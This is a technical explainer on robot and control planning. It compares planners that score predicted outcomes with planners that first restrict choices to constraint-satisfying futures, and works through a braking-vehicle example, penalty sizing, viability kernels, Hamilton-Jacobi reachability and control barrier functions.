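# Planning from predicted futures and planning from admissible futures: what changes when feasibility is checked before the action is chosen

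## Two planning loops and the terms for comparing them

A planner is a program that chooses the next action for a system, such as a robot or a chemical plant, by working out what could follow from each action. Planners differ in when they deal with rules that the system must never break. A predict-then-evaluate planner predicts the outcomes of many candidate plans, scores the predictions and begins carrying out the plan with the best score. A feasibility-first planner starts by working out which futures the system can reach without breaking a rule, then chooses its next action only from those futures.

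Both planning loops use a state, actions, a model and a horizon. The state is everything about the system that affects what happens next, such as a car's position and speed. An action is whatever the planner can set at each step, such as the pressure on the brake. The model takes a state and an action and returns the next state. Engineers may derive it from physics or train it on data. The horizon is the number of steps the planner looks ahead.

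A hard constraint is a condition that must hold at every step and that no amount of reward can offset. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write it as $h(x_{t+i}) \le 0$ for $i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, where $x$ is the state and $h$ is positive when the condition fails. The constraint therefore applies at every future step, but any practical planner looks only a few steps ahead.

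### The two loops

A predict-then-evaluate planner repeats five steps:

1. Observe the current state.
2. Draw up candidate plans, each $H$ actions long.
3. Use the model to predict the states that each plan leads to.
4. Score every prediction. A predicted violation, if it counts at all, lowers the score.
5. Execute the first action of the best-scoring plan, then go back to 1.

For planners that learn a reward, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give a typical form of the score in step 4:

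$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{j}\,\hat r(z_{t+j},a_{t+j}) + \gamma^{H}\,\hat V(z_{t+H})\right]$$

Here $z$ is the predicted state, $a$ is the action, $\hat r$ is the predicted reward of one step, and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The last term, $\hat V$, estimates the total reward after the horizon. Other planners use the predicted distance to a goal instead of a reward. The formula has no hard constraints. A designer can subtract a penalty from $\hat r$ when a constraint is violated, but enough reward elsewhere in the sum can outweigh it.

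Step 5 discards all but the first action of the plan so that each new plan starts from a fresh observation. In *MA-WAM* (2026), a planner for several agents acting together, this restart keeps the model's errors from accumulating over more than one short horizon. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested replanning on PointMaze, a simulated task in which a ball has to reach a marked region of a maze. One published model succeeded in 77.1% of 144 episodes when it followed a single plan to the end, and in 91.0% when it replanned after every action.

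Choosing the top-scoring plan contributed little to this result. Zhang and Li also executed every plan left in the final round of the search. The top-scoring plan succeeded in 75.7% of episodes, and a plan drawn at random from the same round succeeded in 76.9%. The search had already used the score to narrow down the plans, but the score no longer distinguished good plans from bad ones among those that remained. Replanning made up for part of that, presumably because a ball that has gone the wrong way in a maze can usually come back. Replanning cannot make up for a mistake that later actions cannot undo.

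A feasibility-first planner has a different second line:

1. Observe the current state.
2. Work out the admissible continuations: the sequences of future states that the system can reach from here and that satisfy every hard constraint along the way.
3. Score those, and nothing else.
4. Execute the first action of the best one, then go back to 1.

The two loops differ in when they apply constraints. The first applies them during the scoring step, if at all, while the second applies them before any scoring. The second planner still needs a model to tell what is reachable, and it can use exactly the same score as the first.

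A learned planner can fail on either half of admissibility. Diffusion planners, which generate whole trajectories with the kind of neural network used to generate images, can fail on the "can reach" half. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026) describes the usual procedure: generate many trajectories, rank them by a learned estimate of long-term value, and execute the first action of the highest-ranked one. Because the estimate measures how desirable a trajectory is and not whether the robot can carry out its first action, the highest-ranked trajectory may begin with a step that the robot's dynamics do not allow. The paper argues for treating feasibility as a separate signal.

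### Where the loops are in use

The first loop is the standard way to plan with a learned world model, a neural network trained to predict how the surroundings respond to actions. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how one mechanism proposes behaviour, the model predicts the consequence of each proposal, and a score ranks them. Gao and colleagues list PlaNet, TD-MPC2, DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC as examples. Several of these search by the cross-entropy method, which draws action sequences from a bell curve, keeps the best-scoring ones, refits the curve to them and repeats. The same survey warns that such a search can exploit the model's errors, because it favours actions whose returns the model overestimates.

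Constraints have been used longest in model-predictive control. At every step, the controller solves an optimisation problem over the next $N$ steps that includes limits on states and inputs. It applies the first input, then measures and solves again. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, trace the method to chemical engineering in the 1970s. Chemical plants had temperature limits that engineers could state explicitly, and the plants changed slowly enough for the computers of the time to solve each problem before the next input was due. Robots now solve such problems tens or hundreds of times a second.

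A system's name is not a reliable guide to which loop it runs. The "MPC" in TD-MPC2 stands for model-predictive control, yet it selects actions by predicted return. By contrast, Wang and colleagues describe an earlier method called Safe MPC that learns its model from data but admits only inputs that keep the system safe with high probability.

### A vehicle and a wall

A small example makes the difference easy to calculate. A vehicle is $d$ metres from a wall and moves at $v$ metres per step. At each step the planner picks a change of speed $a$, which can be $-1$ (brake), $0$ (coast) or $+1$ (accelerate). The new speed is $v' = \max(0, v + a)$. The vehicle then moves $v'$ metres, so its new distance from the wall is $d' = d - v'$. The one hard constraint is $d \ge 0$, which means the vehicle may touch the wall but not pass it.

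How much room does the vehicle need? Under full braking from speed $v$ it covers $v-1$ metres, then $v-2$, and so on down to 1 and 0, which adds up to

$$(v-1) + (v-2) + \dots + 1 + 0 = \frac{v(v-1)}{2}.$$

No other choice of actions covers less ground at any step. If full braking runs past the wall, everything else does too. If full braking stops in time, the vehicle can then stand still for ever. A state is viable when some choice of actions keeps the constraints satisfied for ever, so here a state is viable exactly when $d \ge v(v-1)/2$. (Most systems have no such formula, and finding their viable states takes a recursion.)

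The room needed to stop grows with the square of the speed, from 3 metres at speed 3 to 45 metres at speed 10 and 190 metres at speed 20. *The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) derives $v^2/2$ for the same vehicle in continuous time. The formula here is smaller by $v/2$ because the step rule reduces the speed by one unit before the vehicle moves.

Now put the vehicle 8 metres from the wall at speed 3. It needs 3 metres to stop, so the state is viable with room to spare. The three actions lead to these states:

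| Action | Next state (d, v) | Metres needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | (4, 4) | 6 | dead end |
| Coast | (5, 3) | 3 | viable |
| Brake | (6, 2) | 1 | viable |

Suppose a predict-then-evaluate planner has a horizon of two steps. It gives each plan one point per metre covered and subtracts 100 points per metre that the plan ends beyond the wall. It compares nine plans. Accelerating twice covers 9 metres, ends one metre beyond the wall and scores −91. Accelerating and then coasting covers 8 metres, ends exactly at the wall and scores 8, the highest score of the nine. So the planner accelerates, which puts the vehicle at (4, 4).

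The vehicle then observes and plans again. This time all nine plans end beyond the wall. Braking twice overshoots the least, by 1 metre, so the vehicle brakes and reaches (1, 3). On the third step, full braking still carries it 2 metres, but only 1 metre is left, so it hits the wall.

The penalty of 100 did not affect the first decision, and a penalty of a million would not have either, because the winning plan contains no violation to penalize. The forecast ends at the wall, with the vehicle still moving at speed 4. A feasibility-first planner with the same distance objective rules out acceleration because (4, 4) has no admissible continuation that lasts forever. It chooses coasting from the two remaining actions because coasting covers more distance than braking.

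Checking the constraint before scoring the plans is only half of the design. The check also has to establish that the vehicle can continue safely, indefinitely, from wherever the plan ends. A planner that forbade violations outright but checked only the next two steps would admit a plan to accelerate and then coast, because that plan keeps the constraint for two steps, and the vehicle would crash in the same way.

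### Dead ends

The state (4, 4) is a dead end because the vehicle has not yet broken a constraint but can no longer avoid doing so. In robotics, *Inevitable collision states* introduced the term in its title for states from which the system eventually hits an obstacle whatever trajectory it follows. LaValle's example is a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, 2 metres from a large wall. At low speeds, inevitable collision states are nearly the same as the obstacles themselves, and they extend farther from the obstacles as speed rises.

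LaValle gives two more examples. In the first, a small aeroplane flies into a cave of winding corridors where it can neither turn round nor stop. Every state inside the cave may be non-viable. If so, every state outside from which the plane can no longer avoid entering the cave is non-viable too. In the second, a car that cannot reverse has driven up a blind alley. It will never get out, but it can stand still without hitting anything. Its state is therefore viable under the definition used here, which requires only that the car can keep satisfying the constraints, not that it can reach a goal.

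In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) study robots controlled by a large pretrained network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. They define a "safe dead end" as an action that passes the check on the next few movements but leaves no chance of completing the task safely. This is broader than the definition above in two ways. First, it counts failure to finish the task, so the car in the alley would qualify if its destination were elsewhere. Second, it holds the network fixed, so an action leads to a dead end if the network would never find the safe way out, even if a different controller could, whereas no controller can save the vehicle at (4, 4).

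### Why a longer forecast only partly helps

The planner's horizon has to grow with the vehicle's speed, because a vehicle braking from speed $v$ keeps moving for $v-1$ steps. Adding a third step to the two-step planner is enough from (8, 3), where every three-step plan that begins by accelerating ends beyond the wall, but not from (9, 3), one metre farther back. Accelerating from there leads to (5, 4), which is again a dead end because stopping takes 6 metres. The plan "accelerate, brake, brake" still satisfies the constraint throughout the three-step forecast, since it covers exactly 9 metres and ends at the wall at speed 2, and no other plan that does so scores higher.

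Yang and colleagues ran a closely related experiment with a model-predictive controller. A vehicle approaches a fixed obstacle and can brake at up to 10 metres per second squared, and the controller chooses a new action every tenth of a second. Its only objective is to brake as little as possible while keeping the predicted distance to the obstacle at or above zero for the next $n$ steps. With small $n$, some runs that began in viable states ended in a crash because the controller did not brake until the obstacle came within its forecast. In one run with a five-step horizon, the controller reached maximum braking only after the crash had become unavoidable.

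At $n = 10$, the controller stayed safe from almost every state in the viable set, the set of all viable states. Ten steps last one second, in which full braking reduces speed by 10 metres per second, so a faster vehicle would need a longer forecast. The experiment also shows that rewarding distance is not necessary for the crash in the braking example. A controller that only penalises braking also crashes, even though its optimisation includes the constraint and its first forecast satisfies the constraint at every step.

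## What checking feasibility first changes

Under certain conditions the two planners always choose the same action. Suppose both choose from the same candidate plans $P$, and let $A$ be the admissible plans among them. A score $J(p)$ gives each plan a finite number of points. The feasibility-first planner picks the plan with the highest $J$ in $A$. The predict-then-evaluate planner picks from all of $P$ but subtracts an infinite penalty for a violation, so its score $J_\infty(p)$ equals $J(p)$ for plans in $A$ and $-\infty$ for all others. The proof that they agree takes two lines:

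1. If $A$ is not empty, no plan outside $A$ can win, because it scores $-\infty$ and every plan in $A$ scores more.
2. Within $A$ the two scores are equal, so $\arg\max_{p \in P} J_\infty(p) = \arg\max_{p \in A} J(p)$.

Both planners then execute the same first action, provided they break ties in the same way.

The argument depends on four assumptions: the penalty is infinite, the forecast is long enough to show a violation in every inadmissible plan, the model is exact, and at least one candidate is admissible. The order of checking and scoring can matter only if one of these assumptions fails, and even then it may not, since two planners with the same wrong model can choose the same wrong action.

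### A penalty that reward can outbid

Put the vehicle back at 8 metres from the wall and speed 3, and let it plan three steps ahead. It earns one point per metre and loses $L$ points for each step that ends past the wall. These are the best plans with zero, one and two steps past the wall:

| Plan | Metres covered | Steps past the wall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast, coast, brake | 3 + 3 + 2 | 0 | 8 |
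| Accelerate, coast, accelerate | 4 + 4 + 5 | 1 | 13 − L |
| Accelerate three times | 4 + 5 + 6 | 2 | 15 − 2L |

If $L$ is below 2, the planner accelerates all the way. Between 2 and 5 it chooses the second plan, which also crashes. At exactly 5 the first two plans tie, and only above 5 does the planner avoid the crash. (The 8-point plan is admissible only for the three steps of the forecast, because it ends at the wall at speed 2. The best three-step plan that can continue safely for ever covers 7 metres, and $L$ has to exceed 6 for that plan to beat the crash.)

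A value of $L$ that works for one horizon can fail for a longer one. With $L = 6$ and a horizon of six steps, accelerating, coasting and then accelerating four times covers 34 metres with four steps past the wall. This scores 34 − 24 = 10, more than the 8 points available without a crash. The vehicle keeps gaining speed past the wall, so for any fixed $L$, crashing scores higher than not crashing at some horizon.

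Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, remove this loophole by treating a violation as the end of the task: the system stays in the unsafe state for ever and receives $-C$ at every step. They then calculate how large $C$ must be. Let rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, let $\gamma$ be the discount per step, and let $H^*$ be the longest time that can pass between entering a dead end and the violation. An action that leads to a dead end earns at most $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps and $-C$ from then on. A safe action earns at least $r_{\min}$ for ever. The safe action wins whenever

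$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty $C$ must exceed 0.11 if the violation follows within 10 steps, 1.7 if it can take 100 steps, and 151 if it can take 500. This minimum grows exponentially with the delay because discounting shrinks later penalties. The formula covers systems without randomness. *ROSARL* (2023) derives a penalty that minimises the probability of reaching an unsafe state. The size of that penalty depends on how far apart the environment's states are and how well the agent can control its movement between them.

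The shape of the penalty matters as well as its size. Suppose the planner loses $\rho$ points for each metre that the plan ends past the wall. A plan that covers $D > 8$ metres then scores $D - \rho(D - 8)$, which is less than 8 for any $\rho$ above 1, whatever the horizon. Control engineers call this an exact penalty. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) uses a result from Kerrigan and Maciejowski's *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (2000) that, above some threshold weight, a penalty that grows linearly with the violation gives the solution of the hard-constrained problem whenever that problem has one. A squared penalty has no such threshold. Going $x$ metres too far gains $x - \rho x^2$ points, which is largest at $x = 1/(2\rho)$, so the best plan always ends some distance past the wall. *Efficient Computation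 of Feedback Control for Constrained Systems* (2018) shows that the solution with a squared penalty approaches the constrained solution as the weight tends to infinity.

The threshold for an exact penalty is the largest Lagrange multiplier, which is the most points the planner could gain per unit of loosening a constraint. In the example it is one point per metre. In general the designer has to find the maximum over every state from which the problem can be solved. *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015) explains that this is difficult because there is often no explicit description of that set of states. The designer can choose an enormous weight to be safe, but at some point changes in the original objective become too small to detect numerically. Designers often use such weights anyway; *ABC-LMPC* (2020), for instance, replaces constraints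 with penalties of a million and a hundred million.

When outcomes are uncertain, a finite penalty $L$ also determines how much crash risk the planner accepts for a given gain. The planner prefers a plan that gains $g$ points but crashes with probability $p$ whenever $g > pL$. With a penalty of a million, it accepts any crash risk below 1 in 200,000 for a gain of 5 points. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) recommend calculating the crash risk at which the planner is indifferent and comparing it with the risk that people would accept. They examined reward functions from 19 publications on learned driving, and most of those they tested accepted the wrong amount of risk.

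### Violations beyond the forecast

In the earlier two-step example, the penalty was far above the exact threshold, but the forecast stopped at the wall. Thomas and colleagues therefore need a forecast of at least $H^*$ steps, but a longer forecast is more prone to error because each prediction becomes the input to the next. In their tests on simulated robots, 10 steps worked slightly better than 5.

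A feasibility check that covers too few steps fails in the same way, so both loops need information about which states are viable where their forecasts end. The equivalence holds again if the scorer's estimate of later reward, $\hat V$, is $-\infty$ at every dead end. Model-predictive control usually supplies the viability information by requiring the plan's last state to lie in a given set, called the terminal set.

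### Searches that exploit the model's errors

Learned models are never exact, and choosing the best of many predictions makes their errors worse. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, study planners that minimise a cost, the predicted distance to a goal image. They write the predicted cost of a plan as

$$c(a) = c_{\text{real}}(a) + \epsilon(a),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the model's error. If $N$ candidates are about equally good in reality and their errors are independent draws from a bell curve of width $\sigma$, the winner looks better than it is by about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$. This comes to $3.4\sigma$ for 300 candidates and $4.3\sigma$ for 9,000. Decision analysts call the effect the optimizer's curse.

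The effect was large on Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Jia and colleagues measured how well the cost separated successes from failures, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The cost scored 0.94 when computed from the real outcome and 0.54 when computed from the predicted one. When they made the search four times larger, the predicted cost fell on 108 of 112 tasks, but successes went from 45 to 43 with one model and from 27 to 34 with another, a rise that chance could explain. *CriticJEPA* (2026) found the same pattern in a planner that draws random starting candidates and adjusts them in up to 90 steps to lower the predicted cost. The extra optimisation mainly improved the model's score and improved the executed result less.

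Other failures come from the search rather than the model. In 17 of 20 failures on PushT, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, a known solution had a lower predicted cost than all 900 recorded candidates, but the search never tried it. When *IMWM* (2026) replaced a learned model with the true dynamics and kept the same limited search, the planner barely improved. Designers therefore need to distinguish the two causes before choosing a remedy. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) defines model error as the lowest failure rate that any planner could reach with a given model and computing budget, and search error as the rest of the planner's failure rate.

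A feasibility check that uses the same faulty model can be exploited in the same way. Prediction errors let through some plans that would actually violate a constraint, and a larger search finds more of them. The planner then chooses by score among the plans that passed, and those closest to the constraint often score highest.

The check helps more when it relies on different evidence from the score. In *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies*, for example, a diffusion planner that ranked 500 candidate plans by estimated value alone could select paths through the walls of a maze. The paper's method adds a second network that measures how well the first steps of each plan match recorded motion. It drops the worst fifth of the plans and lowers the scores of the rest according to their mismatch. Over 18 benchmark tasks, the average score rose from 95.6 to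 97.7. A designer can also make the check robust by leaving a margin for model error.

### No admissible candidate

A planner that samples its candidates may miss every admissible plan. *Beyond Pure Sampling* (2026) observes that raw samples often violate constraints because sampling does not take the constraints into account. For example, at speed 10 and 45 metres from the wall, the vehicle can still stop, but only by braking at each of the next ten steps. Only one of the $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible ten-step plans satisfies the constraint. A random sample of 300 plans includes it about once in 200 attempts, and a sample of 9,000 about once in seven.

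Keeping the least bad samples can help during a search. If every sample violates a constraint, the method in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) keeps those with the lowest violation cost and draws the next round around them, which moves the search towards admissible plans. But if the search ends without finding one and the planner executes its best sample as usual, it executes a plan that violates a constraint. *Test-Time Constraint-Aware Diffusion Predictive Control* (2026) instead verifies the final candidates. If none passes, the controller tries to repair them for a limited number of extra rounds, and if that fails, it continues with its previous plan.

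In other cases no plan is admissible. At (4, 4) every plan hits the wall, but a scorer still returns the highest-scoring plan, in the same form as on any other step. How sensible that plan is depends on the penalty. With a penalty per metre, the vehicle brakes and passes the wall's position at speed 2. With the flat penalty of $L = 6$ per step and a three-step horizon, every plan spends at least two steps past the wall, so braking doesn't reduce the penalty. The vehicle coasts up to the wall and then accelerates through it at speed 5. An infinite penalty gives no guidance either, because every plan scores $-\infty$.

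A feasibility-first planner in this position has an empty set and cannot choose an action by its normal rule, so its designer has to decide in advance what it should do. Often it should do the least harm, which an exact penalty achieves. A predict-then-evaluate planner can also report that its winning plan carries a penalty, but it doesn't need to do so to run, so its operators may not learn that the constraint can no longer be met.

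### What the check costs

Checking first takes computation. The diffusion planner's extra network added only 6.8% to the time per decision, but it gives no guarantee. Exact methods need far more computation. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, note that computing the viable set by dynamic programming does not scale beyond six continuous state variables. Their test robot had more than 40 observed variables, so they trained a neural network to approximate the set.

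A check can also reduce reward, but Oh and colleagues prove that it need not if it is as permissive as possible. Their safety filter passes every action that keeps the system in the largest viable set and replaces every other action. Safe behaviour goes through this filter unchanged, and any behaviour becomes safe once filtered, so the best filtered behaviour earns as much as the best safe behaviour. The argument fails when the filter uses a smaller set.

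Suppose a cautious designer requires $v(v+1)/2$ metres of room at speed $v$, which is $v$ metres more than the vehicle needs. From (8, 3) the vehicle can no longer coast, because (5, 3) would require 6 metres. It has to brake, and it eventually stops one metre short of the wall. It can never cover that last metre, because reaching the wall at speed 1 would require another metre of room. Yang and colleagues make the general point that a region that excludes the best trajectories also rules out the best policy.

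Finally, the check does not help to choose among the actions that pass it. Standing still for ever is admissible for the vehicle, and so is coasting towards the wall and braking in time. An experiment by Jia and colleagues shows how much can still depend on the score, even when the candidates are all reasonable. They gave a planner 30 action sequences taken from successful demonstrations of similar tasks. In 95% of the Metaworld tasks, at least one of the 30 worked. The model's choice worked in 50%, barely more than the 45% for a random choice. The same cost function, applied to real outcomes, picked a working sequence in 80%.

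### When scoring is the better tool

Many limits are worth exceeding when staying within them would mean giving up too much else. Liebeskind and colleagues simulated a house with a heat pump whose controller had to keep the temperature comfortable while using little energy. They compared controllers that treated the comfortable range as a hard constraint with controllers that were penalized for leaving it. With model-predictive control, the hard version used 7% more energy than the version with the largest ordinary penalty and had 33% less discomfort. With two learned controllers, the hard versions used 30% and 33% more energy. The energy needed to avoid one more degree-hour of discomfort rose about a hundredfold as the penalty approached a hard constraint. A household might reasonably accept some discomfort to save that energy, but a yes-or-no feasibility test rules out that choice.

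The house could also start outside the comfortable range, and it had no cooling, so no controller could satisfy the constraint at every step. The "hard" controllers were scorers with very large weights (1,000 for model-predictive control and up to 100 for the learned ones). *Robust stability properties of soft constrained MPC* gives a similar reason for relaxing constraints, which is that a strict version can be too conservative or have no solution under disturbances.

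Graded risk is harder for a yes-or-no test to handle. Suppose the vehicle's brakes fail on one step in a thousand, and any number of failures can occur in a row. If the test requires every possible future to be safe, it rejects every moving vehicle, because an endless run of failures would carry the vehicle into the wall. If it requires only one safe future, it accepts far too much. A designer can instead limit the probability of a crash to, say, 5%, but the test still treats risks of 0.1% and 4.9% as equal.

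*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) tested a planner that samples many possible futures for each plan and scores them all. The four simulated tasks included hazards that the agent could not undo. When the planner used one predicted future instead, success fell by 17.5 to 26.5 percentage points. The hazards account for this loss, because with them switched off, the planner succeeded with a single predicted future at least 99.5% of the time.

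Oh and colleagues object to relying on averages where a failure would be catastrophic. A limit on the expected penalty for violations still permits disasters if they are rare enough. The disagreement depends largely on whether the designer can state conditions under which failure is impossible. If the brakes always work within a known range of road conditions, the check can guarantee that the vehicle stops. If every action carries some risk, the designer has to specify how much is acceptable, which requires a score or a probability limit.

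A yes-or-no test can handle some uncertainty about the constraints. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) describes a repair robot that may take a reversible action unless it knows that a condition for the action is false, but may take an irreversible one only after verifying every condition. The robot may reach for a spare part based on an old record, because finding the slot empty wastes only a few seconds. It must confirm that a unit's power is off before removing a module, because removing one with the power on would cause permanent damage. The rule works without probabilities but requires a correct list of which actions are irreversible.

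## Computing the set of viable states

A feasibility-first planner has to know which states are viable before it can rule out an action. For the vehicle and the wall, adding up the braking distances was enough to identify them. Where no such formula exists, a computer can start with every state that satisfies the constraint and repeatedly delete any state from which every action leads outside the remaining set, stopping when there are no more to delete.

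### The backward recursion

Write $f(x,u)$ for the state that follows when the planner takes action $u$ in state $x$, and let $K_0$ be the set of all states that satisfy the constraint. Each round computes a new set from the last one:

$$K_{n+1} = \{x \in K_n : \text{some action } u \text{ has } f(x,u) \in K_n\}$$

A round deletes every state from which all actions lead out of the remaining set. When a round deletes nothing, the recursion stops.

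For a vehicle at speed 5, the computation initially allows any distance from 0 upwards. Even under full braking, the vehicle covers 4 metres in the next step, so the first round deletes all states at this speed with less than 4 metres of room. The same round raises the room needed at speed 4 to 3 metres. In the second round, a vehicle braking from speed 5 must therefore have 3 metres left after covering its first 4, and it needs 7 metres in total. The table gives the room needed, in metres, after each round.

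| Round | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 | Speed 4 | Speed 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

Round 5 changes nothing at these speeds, and the last row agrees with the formula $v(v-1)/2$. At speed 5, the last state the recursion deletes is 9 metres from the wall, because a vehicle there can delay the violation until its fourth step. In general, a state deleted in round $n$ leads to a violation within $n$ steps whatever the planner does. Faster vehicles need more rounds, so the recursion finishes only if the vehicle has a top speed.

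Ocaña Anaya, De Lara and colleagues (2009), in *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models*, explain why the result is correct. A viable state always has an action that leads to another viable state, so no round deletes one. If a round deletes nothing, every remaining state has an action that leads back into the remaining set, so the planner can stay there for ever and the remaining states are exactly the viable ones. With infinitely many states, the deletions may go on without end. Unless further conditions hold, the states that survive every round can then include some that are not viable.

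Sometimes one round of the recursion is enough, as when Ocaña Anaya and colleagues apply it to anchovy and their predator, hake, off the coast of Peru. The constraints set a minimum stock and a minimum catch for each species, and the actions are fishing efforts. If both stocks, when at their minimum levels, would at least hold steady under the minimum catch, then a state is viable exactly when taking the minimum catch now leaves both stocks at or above their minimums in the next period. A state can meet every constraint today and still fail this test, for instance if it has enough hake to eat too many anchovy.

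Once the planner has the viable set $K$, it may take any action $u$ in state $x$ for which $f(x,u) \in K$. At speed 5, the vehicle has to brake if it is 10 to 14 metres from the wall. From 15 metres it may also coast, because that takes it to (10, 5). From 21 metres it may accelerate, because that takes it to (15, 6), and stopping from speed 6 takes 15 metres. The planner computes only one step ahead to apply this test, however many steps the braking takes.

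Mathematicians call the viable set the viability kernel, a term from viability theory, which Jean-Pierre Aubin set out in a 1991 book. The theory studies systems, including ecosystems and economies, that have to stay within constraints. Control engineers worked on the same problem separately. In 1971, Bertsekas and Rhodes examined how a controller can keep a state within a target tube, meaning a prescribed set for each time step, and in 1999 Blanchini surveyed the work on invariant sets. A set is control invariant if, from every state in it, some action keeps the next state inside. Aubin called such a set a viability domain. The viable set is the largest control invariant set that satisfies the constraint.

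### Grids and rounding

A real vehicle's distance and speed vary continuously, so a designer usually lays a grid over the states and runs the recursion on the grid points. The next state then tends to fall between points, and the result depends on how the program rounds it. Suppose the vehicle needs 10 metres at speed 5, and the grid contains only even distances. The recursion gives 8 metres if the program rounds each new distance up and 12 if it rounds down.

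Rounding up gives an outer approximation, which contains every viable state but may include non-viable ones. Rounding down gives an inner approximation, which contains only viable states but may leave some out. The standard grid algorithm, which Patrick Saint-Pierre published in 1994, generally gives an outer approximation and includes fewer non-viable points as the grid gets finer, according to *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017). *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) notes that the set computed on a finite grid may be neither an inner nor an outer approximation, and offers a method that errs on the safe side at any resolution. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) gets an inner approximation by treating the rounding error as a disturbance that works against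 the car. A grid point stays in the set only if the car can remain on the track from anywhere in the surrounding cell.

A finer grid reduces the error, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 values per variable, two variables give 10,000 points, six give a trillion and ten give $10^{20}$. Every round has to try the available actions at every remaining point, and Kalisiak's *Toward More Efficient Motion Planning with Differential Constraints* (2008) notes that the number of sampled actions also grows exponentially with the number of controls. When the dynamics are linear and the constraints are convex, a program can represent the whole set by a polytope or by ellipsoids instead of listing points. *A sampling-based approach to scalable constraint satisfaction in linear sampled-data systems* (2014) reviews several such methods, some of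 which scale well.

### Storing the set as a function

For other large systems, designers replace the list of states with a function. Yang and colleagues call $F$ a feasibility function if the states with $F(x) \le 0$ form a control invariant set that satisfies the constraint, or if $F(x) \le 0$ holds exactly when following a given policy satisfies the constraint forever. The planner can then test an action by computing $F(f(x,u))$.

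The table shows three ways to reduce an infinite future to one number, applied to the vehicle under full braking with a discount of $\gamma = 0.9$ per step. As before, $h$ is positive when the constraint fails, so here $h = -d$.

| Function | Definition | At (4, 4), a dead end | At (8, 3), viable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost value | Sum of $\gamma^t$ over all steps $t$ in violation | 8.1 | 0 |
| Constraint decay | $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps to the first violation | 0.81 | 0 |
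| Hamilton-Jacobi | Largest value of $h$ at any step | 2 | −5 |

All three identify the dead end, but only the Hamilton-Jacobi function also measures how much margin a viable state has. The other two are zero in every viable state, so a small error in a learned approximation can misclassify a state. Yang and colleagues consider the Hamilton-Jacobi function better suited to constraints that vary continuously, such as the distance to an obstacle.

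### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the worst violation that the system will ever reach if the planner does its best to avoid one. Its defining equation is

$$F(x) = \max\{h(x),\ \min_u F(f(x,u))\}.$$

The worst value of $h$ from now on is either its present value or the worst value that follows the best available action. For the vehicle, the solution is $F(d,v) = v(v-1)/2 - d$. A program can find it by starting with $F_0 = h$ and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. After $n$ rounds, the states with $F_n(x) \le 0$ are exactly those in $K_n$, so this is the backward recursion with a number attached to each state.

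The method can also include disturbances, such as wind. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, describe it as a game between two players, one of whom steers away from the unsafe states while the other steers towards them. Their example is a pair of aircraft that must stay five miles apart, in which the planner controls one and treats the other as the opponent. With a disturbance $w$, the equation becomes

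$$F(x) = \max\{h(x),\ \min_u \max_w F(f(x,u,w))\}.$$

The disturbance comes second in this formula, so it can respond to the planner's action. If a slippery road can add as much as one metre to each step in which the vehicle moves, the room needed at speed 5 rises from 10 metres to 14.

The method's name comes from the continuous-time version, in which $f$ gives the rate of change of the state and a partial differential equation replaces the recursion:

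$$\max\left\{\frac{\partial F}{\partial t} + \min_u \max_w \nabla F \cdot f(x,u,w),\ \ h(x) - F\right\} = 0$$

At the end of the period considered, $F$ equals $h$, and a solver works backwards from there. At any earlier time, either the current value of $h$ is the worst that will occur, or $F$ stays constant while both players make their best moves.

An exact solution gives the strongest guarantee of the methods in this section. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) explains that the exact solution finds the control invariant set that contains all others satisfying the constraint. The solution also provides a controller, because the action that minimises $F$ at the next step keeps a viable state viable.

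The usual solvers work on a grid, so, as with the recursion, the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Bansal and colleagues describe how splitting a system into smaller, overlapping subsystems can avoid much of this computation, and cite results for drone models with six and ten state variables. Where an exact split is impossible, a designer can treat some variables as disturbances. This loses accuracy, but the designer can choose the direction of the error.

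### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function avoids solving for the whole future by placing a condition on the next state. It is a function $B$ that is positive wherever the constraint fails. In addition, every state with $B(x) \le 0$ must have an action that satisfies

$$B(f(x,u)) \le (1-\gamma)\,B(x), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1.$$

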